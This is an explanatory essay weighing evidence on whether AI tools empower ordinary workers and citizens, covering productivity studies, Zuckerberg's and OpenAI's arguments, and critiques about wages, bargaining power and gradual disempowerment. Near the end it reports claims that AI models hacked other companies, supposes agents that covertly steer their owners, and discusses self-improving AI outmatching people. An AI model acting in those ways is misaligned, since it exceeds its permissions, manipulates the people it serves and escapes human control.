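# Does AI empower everyone? The positive-sum argument and the evidence on what AI tools let ordinary people do

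## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools such as chatbots and coding assistants write, translate, program and analyse on request. AI agents carry out many steps of a task by themselves after one instruction. The companies that make these tools and some economists argue that the tools empower everyone. In their view, AI lets each person do more, and one person's gain need not be another's loss. Critics answer that the tools favour people who already have skills, lower the market value of those skills, make users dependent, or send the gains to employers and AI companies.

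OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) opens with the sentence "We create AI in order to empower people". In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg predicted that with better tools "each person will become more capable of shaping the future, not less". In a reply carried by the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment". Both sides could be partly right, because a person can write better reports with a chatbot and still lose their job to it.

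### Four claims in one

The word "empower" covers four claims that people often confuse. The first is that people produce more with an AI tool, or produce better work in the same time. The second is that people who could do least gain most, so the tool narrows the performance gap, the difference in results between stronger and weaker performers or between more and less educated people. The third is that people can do things they could not do before, as when someone who has never programmed builds a working app. This comes closest to the ordinary sense of empowerment, an increase in what a person can do and choose to do, and it can happen without any rise in income. The fourth is that people keep the benefit, as pay, free time or a skill that remains when the tool is gone.

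Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Suppose an AI assistant lets a trainee bookkeeper close twice as many accounts a day. The trainee's output has risen, but if the senior bookkeepers also doubled their pace, the trainee has not caught up with them. The trainee may also be no closer to handling a tax audit alone. And if the firm pays a monthly salary, the firm, not the trainee, profits from the extra accounts until someone renegotiates the salary.

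### Positive-sum does not mean that everyone gains

Supporters often call AI positive-sum, meaning that its gains exceed its losses. Poker is zero-sum because every chip one player wins is a chip another loses. Trade is usually positive-sum, since each party gets something it values more than what it gives up. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, the technology writer Ramez Naam describes dealings between AI companies and their customers as positive-sum, and expects users to get most of the value.

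A positive-sum change can still leave some people worse off. Imagine that the businesses in a town replace their translators with an AI tool. They save $60,000 a year in fees and earn another $40,000 in profit from new foreign customers. The businesses are $100,000 better off, the translators are $60,000 worse off, and the town as a whole gains $40,000. The businesses could repay the translators in full and still come out ahead, but they don't have to. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Calling a change "positive-sum" means only that it is an improvement in the Kaldor–Hicks sense, and it counts a dollar lost by a translator as equal to a dollar gained by a prosperous firm.

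### Two ways to measure a gap

The claim about distribution is also easy to misread. Suppose Ana produces 10 units of work a day and Ben produces 100, and both then get an AI tool.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 15 | +5 (50 per cent) |
| Ben | 100 | 120 | +20 (20 per cent) |
| Ratio, Ben to Ana | 10 | 8 | narrower |
| Difference, Ben minus Ana | 90 | 105 | wider |

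Both gain, but Ana gains more in percentage terms and Ben gains more in units, so a researcher can correctly report either a narrower or a wider gap from the same data. Which measure matters depends on the purpose. An employer deciding whether Ana is worth hiring may care that it now takes eight workers like her to match Ben, down from ten. But if both earn a dollar a unit, the gap in their daily pay has grown by $15.

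When Ana gains 50 per cent and Ben gains 20 per cent, the two measures agree only if Ana starts at more than two-fifths of Ben's level, because only then does the difference between them shrink. In this example she starts at a tenth. The measures also agree when the strongest performers gain almost nothing. That is roughly what happened in a customer-support study summarised by the economist Alex Imas in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, where the least experienced agents improved by 30 to 35 per cent and the best hardly improved at all.

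Whether AI narrows a gap also depends on which groups a study compares. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports a learning experiment in which access to a chatbot narrowed the gaps between students with higher and lower grades and between those with more and less prior knowledge. But it opened a new gap between students who were good at working with the AI and those who were not.

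### What each kind of study can show

A randomised experiment assigns access to a tool by chance. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss with a business problem. They had to diagnose it from a short report and propose a solution. Some worked alone, while others had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. Because access was random, the two groups were alike on average in ability, motivation and all other traits, including those nobody measured. Any difference in their scores therefore comes from the tool or from luck, and luck matters less as the sample grows.

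Results of this kind usually come in standard deviations (SDs). A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the scores form a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average, and someone one SD above it has beaten about 84 per cent of the group. The unit lets researchers compare a test marked out of 10 with one marked out of 200. Cruces and colleagues used the less educated participants without AI as their yardstick. Without AI, the more educated scored 0.548 SD higher, which on a bell curve puts their average member ahead of about 71 per cent of the less educated. Access to the assistant raised the less educated by 1.242 SD and the more educated by 0.834 SD. The new gap follows by subtraction:

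0.548 + (0.834 − 1.242) ≈ 0.14 SD

The assistant thus closed about three-quarters of the gap between the two groups' scores on this task. These figures can't show whether the ratio of the groups' useful output also fell, because scores in standard deviations have no natural zero and dividing one by the other would be meaningless.

The comparison is also between people *offered* the assistant and people not offered it. About 84 per cent of those offered it used it during the task, and Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13 per cent of those not offered it used some AI anyway. Using the assistant therefore probably had a larger effect than being offered it. The distinction matters more outside an experiment, where people aren't given a tutorial and a well-defined task, and those who never open the tool gain nothing from it.

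Experiments can underestimate the benefit of AI when people refuse to work without it. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found that experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with the AI tools of early 2025. It began a second experiment in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that some developers would not join because they would have to do half their work without AI, and that 30 to 50 per cent of those who did join were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed the tasks where AI was likely to help most. Developers who returned from the first experiment took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more, and METR thinks the true saving was probably larger.

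When researchers can't assign a tool at random, they can compare users with non-users before and after it arrives. If users' pay rises from 100 to 108 while non-users' pay rises from 90 to 98, both groups have gained 8, so the tool's estimated effect is zero. This comparison removes fixed differences between the groups, but not differences in how their pay would have changed without the tool. If ambitious workers adopt AI early and would have won promotions anyway, the estimate will wrongly count those promotions as an effect of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, made such a comparison by linking surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official monthly records. *Large language models, small labor market effects*, another version of the same study, rules out effects on earnings or hours above 2 per cent after two years, even for workers who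 reported large gains from AI. The design's strength is its use of real pay in real jobs, but the records end in December 2024, before most people had used an AI agent.

Usage logs are AI companies' records of what people ask for and what they get. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, classified users' conversations and found that 93 per cent produced an identifiable output, most often an explanation (17 per cent) or a document or report (15 per cent). Logs cover a huge number of real tasks and do not depend on anyone's memory. But they end with the session, so they cannot show whether the report won a contract or the app found a customer, and they leave out people who don't use the tools. Patterns in the logs can also have more than one explanation. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported Anthropic's finding that people who had used Claude for six months or more succeeded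 more often than newcomers, even on similar tasks. Practice may be the reason, but disappointed users may also have given up, or the early adopters may have been more capable to begin with.

Surveys can show things the other methods miss, such as why people avoid a tool and whether they feel better off. They are least reliable on quantities. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some tasks so quick that people take on work they would once have skipped. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building a data dashboard that would once have taken days and that the project hardly needed. People also misjudge their own speed. *What is the impact of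 AI on productivity?* (Imas) describes METR's early-2025 experiment, in which developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, when it had slowed them down.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. In Anthropic's survey of some 9,700 Claude users, roughly 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which employ 4 per cent of American workers.

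### From a task to an economy

Even a flawless experiment on a task holds jobs, prices and hiring fixed. In the translators' case, a trial might find that an AI tool doubles the pages each can finish in an hour. A translator who alone has the tool can earn twice as much at the going rate, but if all of them have it, the rate will probably fall. Agencies will then need fewer translators if clients want only a few more pages, though they may need more if the lower price attracts people who never paid for translation before. The trial can't show which of these will happen, because its result is the same in every case. Cruces and colleagues accordingly say that the effects on the labour market are beyond the scope of their experiment.

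A result may not hold for the next version of the tool either, even if the job never changes. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models a job as a bundle of tasks in which a worker hands a task to the machine only if the machine does it better. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a job has two tasks and output is the square root of the product of the worker's two skill levels. A strong worker with skills of 4 and 9 produces 6, and a weak one with skills of 1 and 4 produces 2. If a tool can perform the first task at level 4, the weak worker adopts it and rises to 4, while the strong worker has no use for it. The difference in output falls from 4 to 2. When the tool reaches level 25, both workers use it and produce 10 and 15. The difference grows to 5, more than it was without the tool, because the strong worker is still better at the task the tool cannot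 do. The ratio of their outputs falls from 3 to 1.5 with the first version and stays there with the second. An experiment with a weak chatbot could therefore find that the difference in output narrows, even though a better chatbot would widen it.

Estimating national gains from gains on tasks takes several more steps. *Miracle or Myth?*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, combines measured gains on tasks with the share of activities that AI can affect and the share of firms likely to adopt it, then models how the effects pass between industries. If a tool raises output by 30 per cent on a fifth of all work, and half of the firms concerned adopt it, the first-round gain is 3 per cent. Bottlenecks can reduce the gain further. Imas points out that a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it.

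Supporters and critics disagree mainly over a few questions, and no single kind of study answers them all. Do weaker performers gain most, or do skilled users pull further ahead? Can a layperson with an AI tool do work that used to need a specialist, and what happens to writers and artists when anyone can produce a passable story or picture? How much can people still do once the tool is taken away? Who uses these tools, and are users right when they say AI helps? When two people compete for one job, or two sides for one verdict, is either better off if both have better help? When output rises, how much of the money goes to workers, and how much to their employers and the companies that sell the AI?

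## The case that AI empowers everyone

The fullest recent statement of this case is the essay that Mark Zuckerberg published for Meta in August 2026. OpenAI's leaders, the investor Reid Hoffman and Ramez Naam have supplied parts that Zuckerberg treats briefly or leaves out. None of them defends every step below, but their texts fit together into one argument:

1. Societies grow prosperous mainly because individuals pursue their own aims, so a tool that lets individuals do more makes society richer.
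2. People will use AI mainly to invent new things, and what individuals can do will grow at least as fast as machines take over existing work.
3. Almost everyone will be able to get capable AI and will learn to get value from it.
4. People who don't use AI will benefit too, because others will serve them better.
5. Competition among AI companies will leave most of the value with users.
6. If everyone has AI, people and institutions will keep one another in check, and nobody will be able to use it to dominate the rest.

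Conclusion: AI will leave almost everyone able to do more, and better off.

Several of these authors profit if readers agree. Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki are OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist. In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, an excerpt from *Superagency* (2025), his book with Greg Beato, Hoffman discloses that he sits on Microsoft's board, invested early in OpenAI and has stakes in other AI firms. He says he invests in AI because he expects it to do good. These financial interests are a reason to check the authors' facts, but whether the argument is sound depends on its premises.

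### Individuals as the source of prosperity

Zuckerberg cites the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop before they built an aeroplane, and Michael Faraday, a bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity. In Meta's essay he claims only that such advances rarely come from established institutions *alone*. The word "alone" matters because Faraday made his discovery at the Royal Institution, which gave him a laboratory and a salary. Zuckerberg also makes an argument that does not depend on growth. Because people disagree about what makes a good life, he thinks each person should decide what to use AI for.

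The premise holds only if people mainly lack what AI can supply, such as know-how or a skilled assistant. Sometimes they do. Zuckerberg's eight-year-old daughter can program her ideas and, in an evening, make videos that would once have taken him months. But someone with a flawless plan for a bakery still needs an oven, a lease and customers. Zuckerberg answers that people are starting to realise ideas without raising money or building large teams. This is most plausible for software, video and other products that cost little beyond labour.

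Gains for individuals also have to add up to a gain for society. Tech Policy Press's *No, Zuckerberg, the Future Is Not Just for Individuals* raises the possibility that people who rely on private AI agents will gradually stop building the ties with one another that a society needs.

### Invention and automation

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 note, Zuckerberg set Meta apart from companies that want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output". His 2026 essay adds an economic reason to expect invention to win. Computing power is finite, so using it for one purpose means giving up another.

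Suppose the compute needed to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work could instead do $500 worth of drug design. A bookkeeper who charges $30 an hour keeps the job, even if AI would keep better books, because the compute is worth more elsewhere. Now suppose compute becomes a hundred times more plentiful. If there is always another drug worth as much as the last, replacing the bookkeeper still means giving up $500, so the bookkeeper keeps the job. But if the best remaining use of that compute is worth only $5, AI can do the bookkeeping for less than $30 an hour.

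The argument therefore holds only if there are more good ideas than the available computing power can pursue. Zuckerberg believes there will be, because he thinks the number of valuable things AI can invent is unlimited. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants to drive the cost of AI infrastructure "way down", which would make this condition harder to meet.

Zuckerberg treats the outcome as uncertain. He expects a much harder transition for workers if the companies that automate office work take the lead. He mentions "recent statistics" that favour the better outcome but gives no figures. Much also depends on who pays for the AI, since a firm may prefer saving a salary this year to funding a risky invention.

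Invention and automation can also overlap. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, but one of OpenAI's three main goals is to build an automated AI researcher. They think AI may be doing a significant share of the company's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028. They want the automated researcher to speed up discovery, which it would do by taking over tasks that researchers now perform.

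### Access and the capability overhang

OpenAI uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. A large gap would mean that people could gain a great deal even if AI stopped improving. To narrow the gap, OpenAI offers a free, ad-supported version of ChatGPT, publishes data on how AI is changing work, and designs products that people can adapt to uses the company did not foresee. It expects AI to raise the floor for everyone as well as the ceiling.

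Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America in the 1920s. Pumps and refrigerators ended some of the hardest daily work, though many of the benefits arrived unevenly. The comparison is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence about how much people benefit once they have it, because a chatbot's value depends on what its user thinks to ask, whereas a light bulb works equally well for everyone. OpenAI itself says heavy users can produce more economically valuable work than typical ones. The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for will close for everyone only if AI becomes so easy to use that skill stops mattering, or if people who now use it little learn to use it well.

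People also need lasting access to AI that is good enough to compete with what others have. Meta promises free versions for billions of people but plans to auction extra computing power. Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", where resilience is society's ability to withstand the disruptions AI causes.

### Benefits for people who don't use AI

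Hoffman's term "superagency" describes what happens when so many people have gained abilities from AI that the effects compound through society, according to Arango's review, *Superagency*. In Fast Company's *Reid Hoffman says that AI can give you superpowers*, Hoffman gives the example of a car, which helps its owner get around but also lets a doctor make house calls to people who have no car. Similarly, he says, a patient who never opens a chatbot benefits if the radiologist reading their scan has an AI assistant.

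Such effects, which economists call positive externalities, are the argument's best answer to the worry that some people will never use AI. But they depend on the professional using the tool well. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), the labour economist David Autor describes an experiment that gave some radiologists predictions from an AI that was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the doctors in the study. Their diagnoses did not improve. They often overrode confident predictions and often deferred to uncertain ones over their own better judgement. Autor concludes that doctors need training in how to use AI. Hoffman's patient would benefit only after the doctor had that training.

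Other people's new powers can also do harm. Hoffman observes that a telephone lets its owner call others but also lets others, including fraudsters, call the owner. He also grants that cars put carriage drivers out of work and that people will lose jobs to "a human using an AI". He hopes AI will help them become that human or find different work, but he expects some suffering along the way. Non-users gain on balance only if better and cheaper services outweigh the new nuisances and any income they lose.

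### Competition among AI companies

Suppose an AI report is worth $50 to a customer and costs $1 to produce. A company with no rivals could charge $40 and keep most of the value. If several companies offer nearly the same report, each can win customers by charging less, until the price approaches $1 and the customer keeps almost $49.

Naam believes the AI market is competitive. In the year before his 2026 article, the top position on AI benchmarks changed hands 14 times among four companies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best that American companies had released. The price of using AI had fallen by as much as a hundredfold in less than a year. Naam also sees no sign that a lead in quality or customers helps an AI company improve faster, the way each new member makes a social network more useful to the others. He cites an estimate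 that consumers get far more value from AI than its makers earn in revenue.

These are good reasons to doubt that one company will dominate soon, but they would be weaker if customers found it hard to switch. The personal agents that Zuckerberg promises could make switching hard. An agent that knows a person's health, finances and friendships is harder to replace than a search engine, unless the person can take that knowledge to a rival. Naam's comparison also covers only released models, so it would miss a company that kept its best model for itself, which Zuckerberg calls the most dangerous scenario for the balance of power.

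The "users" who benefit from low prices may be employers, such as a call centre that buys an AI assistant, rather than the staff who work with it.

### The balance of power

The last premise is needed because broad gains would be worth little if one company or government could use AI to take them away. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg rejects the hope that a single superintelligence, an AI beyond human capacity, could look after everyone. People's values conflict, he argues, so any such system would have to favour some people over others. He would rather give everyone AI and let competing interests restrain one another, as they do in a democracy. One person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost any computer system, he says, but if everyone had such skills, people would find and repair the flaws. He applies the same reasoning to lawyers in court.

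This works only where defence can keep up with attack. An attacker needs only one weakness, so a defender has to fix them all. Zuckerberg accepts that his balance of power requires those who defend society to always have more resources than those who threaten it, and he proposes that AI companies give the government early versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems.

He also describes how the balance could fail altogether. An AI that improves itself might get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same electricity. If it ran on 2 per cent of the world's computing power, it would have the equivalent of 200 units against 98 for everybody else. Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to spend enough on self-improving AI to stay competitive, while devoting most of their computing power to people's own goals. Staying competitive is the harder part, because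 in this example people have 98 per cent of the computing power and are still outmatched. They are safe only if the efficiency gain reaches them quickly.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long favoured decentralised AI, shares Zuckerberg's aim but doubts that Meta can achieve it. In a reply summarised by Shimabukuro (2026), he calls the plan "home ownership in a company town", because people would have agents while Meta controlled the infrastructure and the licences. Open-weight models partly meet this objection, since people can run them on machines other than Meta's. Altman goes further than Zuckerberg, writing that access is not enough and that democratic processes, not AI companies alone, should settle the key decisions about AI.

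### Autor's version: expert work for more people

Even if all six premises hold, some people could lose their livelihoods, like the translators in the earlier example. Zuckerberg expects new jobs to replace the lost ones, while Altman writes that governments "may need to consider new economic models" for everyone to share in the prosperity. Autor offers a more specific account of how ordinary workers could gain.

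Autor observes that expertise earns a premium when a task requires it and few people have it. In 2022 the median American air traffic controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Both prevent collisions, but controllers need years of training. Autor argues that computers widened such gaps by taking over clerical and production work that followed explicit rules, and by giving doctors, lawyers and managers easier access to the information they base their judgements on. Many people who would once have held the clerical jobs ended up in low-paid service jobs.

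Autor argues that AI could reverse this because it learns from examples and can therefore support judgement, which older software could not. His example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs, as only doctors once did. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay reached $125,900. Electronic records helped them make decisions. But the occupation exists because nurses and doctors set up training and certification and won changes to the law despite opposition from the doctors' main lobby. Autor thinks that with AI, nurse practitioners could take on more of the work in medicine, and workers with some training could do the same in law, teaching and programming.

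Autor promises beginners less than Zuckerberg does, because he does not expect AI to let untrained people do high-stakes work. Someone who has never held electrical pliers and replaces a fuse box by following an online video risks a fire if the wiring differs from what the video shows. A person with basic electrical training might need only the video. Autor calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

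The middle class gains only if AI reduces the training that expert work requires without eliminating that training. Nurse practitioners earn well partly because the required degree and licence limit their number. If AI let any nurse do the job after a short course, patients would pay less, but nurse practitioners' wage premium would shrink too. Autor himself warns of a future in which "no one is an expert because everyone is an expert".

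Demand must also grow as prices fall. Autor considers it almost limitless in health care, education and software, but it did not grow enough to preserve jobs in farming, whose share of American employment fell from about 35 per cent in 1900 to around 1 per cent in 2022. He is less confident than Zuckerberg that new work will make up for such losses. He writes that no economic law makes new work appear as fast as automation removes old work, and recent evidence suggests that automation is moving faster. The people who lose their jobs are also unlikely to get the new ones. In the Industrial Revolution, five decades passed before working-class living standards began to rise.

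Autor wrote in 2024, when AI mostly gave advice or produced a first draft for a worker to finish. An agent that completes the whole task leaves less for a partly trained worker to add. A nurse practitioner would still have a patient to examine, but an agent might both draft and check a contract before a paralegal sees it.

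## The case that AI narrows or concentrates what people can do

Two years after describing how AI could rebuild the middle class, Autor made a more guarded argument with Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) warns that a tool can expand what people can do and still lower the value of their skills. Other critics worry more about influence than pay. They argue that employers and governments listen to people partly because they need people's work, and that a free AI agent might not make up for losing that influence.

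### Three tools for one job

The United States had about 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024. The job takes specialised training and federal certification, and median pay was $79,000. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for this kind of work.

The Automator is a hard hat with cameras, microphones and heat sensors. It tells the wearer what to do at each step, so "any kid with a screwdriver" can service an airliner. Because the work is now easy to learn, airlines stop paying for training they no longer need. Mechanics' pay falls even if airlines hire more of them.

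The Assistant is for people who already know aircraft maintenance. A mechanic uploads photographs and readings from the aircraft, and the Assistant suggests tests and repairs and fills in the paperwork. It also generates practice cases. Mechanics can now fix rare faults they previously couldn't. Junior mechanics benefit most and now compete with senior mechanics for the difficult jobs, which may hurt the senior mechanics.

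Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft. Hardly anyone does this work yet and demand for it is growing, so the retrained mechanics don't undercut anyone.

The Automator might rank first in an experiment that measured only how well people perform with each tool, because it would improve complete beginners' performance the most. It would also hurt mechanics' pay the most.

### Five kinds of technology

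Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds by how they affect the demand for skill. Most of their examples come from electrical work. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' skill | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
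| Capital-augmenting: existing machines improve | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating: a machine takes over a task | A robot that installs cable | Down | Falls |
| Expertise-leveling: less expert people can do an expert's task | A finger clip that reads blood oxygen without a laboratory | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Up or down |
| Task-creating: new work needs new skill | Fibre-optic networks | Up | Rises |

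As in the translators' case, a tool that everyone adopts can push prices down far enough to leave workers poorer. Suppose an electrician wires 10 rooms a week at $100 each, and a new cable stripper raises that to 15 rooms. Weekly earnings rise from $1,000 to $1,200 if the price per room drops to $80, but fall to $900 if it drops to $60.

Automation can save workers time without affecting the skill they are paid for. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which made typing and editing faster. But they resisted AI, including in their 2023 strike, because studios pay them to craft stories and AI could make that work cheap.

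Ride-hailing apps show how expertise-leveling technology can help some workers and hurt others. A driver with the app no longer needs to know the city, so almost anyone with a car can compete with taxi drivers. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose steeply, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the economy-wide average. Some of that fall may reflect newcomers who drive part-time. Even so, Acemoglu and colleagues think the apps probably lowered the earnings of established drivers while opening work to many people who preferred it to their alternatives. Driverless taxis now threaten the jobs of both established drivers and newcomers.

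In this scheme, only the creation of new tasks counts as "unambiguously pro-worker", because it raises demand for skilled people without making anyone's existing skill more common. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980 much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial, and it often required more formal education than displaced factory and clerical workers had. New work can also pay badly if anyone can learn it quickly, as with most of the 1.5 million jobs that Amazon created between 2000 and 2024.

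### Why markets might build too few task-creating tools

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms may neglect tools that should make both workers more productive and the firm more money, because managers care about how much of the output goes to shareholders as well as how much there is. Suppose a firm produces $100 million a year and pays half of it to workers whose knowledge it cannot replace. An automation tool reduces output to $95 million, after its cost is deducted, but lets the firm cut pay to $35 million. The owners' share rises from $50 million to $60 million. Workers lose $15 million, more than the owners gain, so the change is negative-sum, but the firm still has good reason to make it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

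AI developers then build what these firms want to buy. American tax law adds to the bias by taxing employment more heavily than investment in software. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the AI field's focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people at nearly everything. Researchers who think AGI is near, they argue, see little point in building tools for human experts.

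Acemoglu and colleagues say that there are no authoritative estimates of how much this distorts the market and that their own evidence is anecdotal. They also consider whether tools for experts are just less profitable, but they doubt it, partly because AI makes mistakes. A machine that replaces a doctor must be nearly flawless, whereas a stethoscope only has to help the doctor. This reason becomes weaker as AI becomes more reliable.

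### Gans's reply

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition of "pro-worker" contradicts itself. It requires a technology to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable when few people have it. He adds that education is itself expertise-leveling. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Universal schooling ended their advantage, but people did not conclude that schools were anti-worker.

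The contradiction is less strict than it looks, because scarcity depends on demand as well as supply. If the number of spacecraft mechanics doubles while the number of spacecraft quadruples, more people have the skill and each can still earn more. But the advantage lasts only while demand stays ahead of supply. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that today's trainees may one day resent a better version of Liftoff that trains their rivals faster. Task creation can turn into expertise-leveling within a few years, so the line between them is less firm than it appears in the table.

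The comparison with schooling also shows how demanding the standard is. A technology is not unambiguously pro-worker if any group of workers loses its premium, even if many more people gain. Yet when specialists lose their advantage, other people benefit because they can finally afford legal help or enter a trade that used to be closed. Acemoglu and colleagues partly accept this. They call expertise-leveling ambiguous rather than harmful, and want looser licensing rules so that nurse practitioners and paralegals can take on more expert work.

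However, AI differs from schooling in two ways that support the critics. People who learn to read keep the skill when they change jobs, but a beginner with the Automator can service aircraft only as long as the airline supplies the hat. Schools also took generations to spread literacy, while a software update could make a skill common in months, leaving experts little time to move to other work.

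Gans also finds no market failure behind the call for pro-worker AI as clear as the one with fossil fuels, where polluters did not pay for the damage they caused. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that officials are bad at predicting what a technology will do to jobs. Cash machines, for example, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

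Acemoglu and colleagues identify a clear market failure, in which a firm profits by shrinking total output, but they lack evidence of how often this happens with AI. Their case is therefore stronger for taxing workers and software alike than for publicly funding particular kinds of AI, because the tax policy would not require officials to judge individual tools.

### When nobody needs people's work

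Both sides of the dispute over pay assume that employers will keep needing workers. If they don't, workers will lose bargaining power as well as wages. When nurses strike, a hospital negotiates because it cannot treat patients without them. If machines could do all the nurses' work, the hospital could wait out the strike, even if every nurse had a highly capable AI agent to help draft better demands.

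In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) applies the same reasoning to governments. The essay appeared on OpenAI's blog but gives Ball's views, not the company's. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and taxpayers to fund them. If machines do the fighting and administration, and data centres supply the revenue, a government can manage without its people's cooperation. Ball warns that people could keep voting and still lose their power.

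In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare an economy where AI replaces workers to one that lives on oil. A government that taxes wages has a reason to educate its citizens, because educated workers pay more tax. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect them, and many do. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentive to neglect people. They predict that firms will first stop hiring juniors and then replace existing staff from the bottom of the hierarchy up.

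Their argument also applies to the inventors and founders Zuckerberg is counting on. A poor person with a great idea has power over rich investors today because talent is rare and nobody can copy it. Drago and Laine agree that current AI tools make it easier to start a company. But once AI can run a company by itself, an investment fund could launch hundreds of start-ups without needing any founders.

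Drago and Laine think the best outcome, if nobody changes course, is a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone would live well on shared wealth but few would have the power to change their place in society. Norway is also evidence against the grimmer forecasts, because it was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. A government with strong institutions may keep serving people it no longer needs, and Drago and Laine recommend strengthening democratic institutions before AI strains them.

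*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people could lose power to AI without anyone planning it. People influence institutions directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because economies and states need human workers to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the indirect influence may matter more. For example, the need for educated workers pushed the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan to invest in schooling, which helped lead both countries to democracy.

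In their account, firms that hand more decisions to AI outcompete firms that don't. As wages shrink, people have less money to spend and so less influence over what the economy produces. The companies that gain use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Each step can seem reasonable to those who take it, and a firm or country that refuses falls behind.

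People might grow richer as this happens. Suppose they control 90 per cent of the spending in an economy of 100 units, which then grows to 1,000 units while their share falls to 20 per cent. They now spend 200 units instead of 90, but AI systems and the organisations they run control the other 800. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people also become poorer, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford some necessities.

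Evidence from the next few years may not settle whether Kulveit and colleagues are right. In a simple model they present, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. Rising wages would therefore fit both their account and Zuckerberg's.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such forecasts, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped short of some essential work, the people who did that work would keep their leverage. People can also keep their influence after they stop working. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. But they live in countries where most other adults work and the army still needs human recruits, so their example cannot show what would happen if a state needed nobody.

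### Access to an agent and control over it

Zuckerberg's answer to such fears is to give everyone a superintelligent agent, but Anthony Aguirre doubts that the agents would obey. In a reply reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Aguirre noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and asked why Meta thought that it, or anyone, could control something far more capable. According to the title of an essay on his website, Keep the Future Human, superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". He wants governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development and steer companies towards tools that people can control. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) also opposes concentrated power, so Aguirre shares Zuckerberg's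 fear but disagrees with his remedy.

An AI agent's popularity is weak evidence that it serves its users. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg argues that people won't trust an agent that acts against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise their agents, developers must have solved the problem of making agents serve their users. But an agent could be excellent at booking flights and still steer its owner towards certain products without the owner noticing, or fail in a rare emergency that doesn't come up in daily use.

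Someone other than the user may control an AI agent, even a reliable one. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps for low-paid workers. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant, advises cleaners on tasks such as removing a grease stain, and its makers want to give them more independence. Amazon's delivery drivers have access to the Flex app, but Amazon decides what it does and uses it to hire, monitor and dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two apps use much the same technology.

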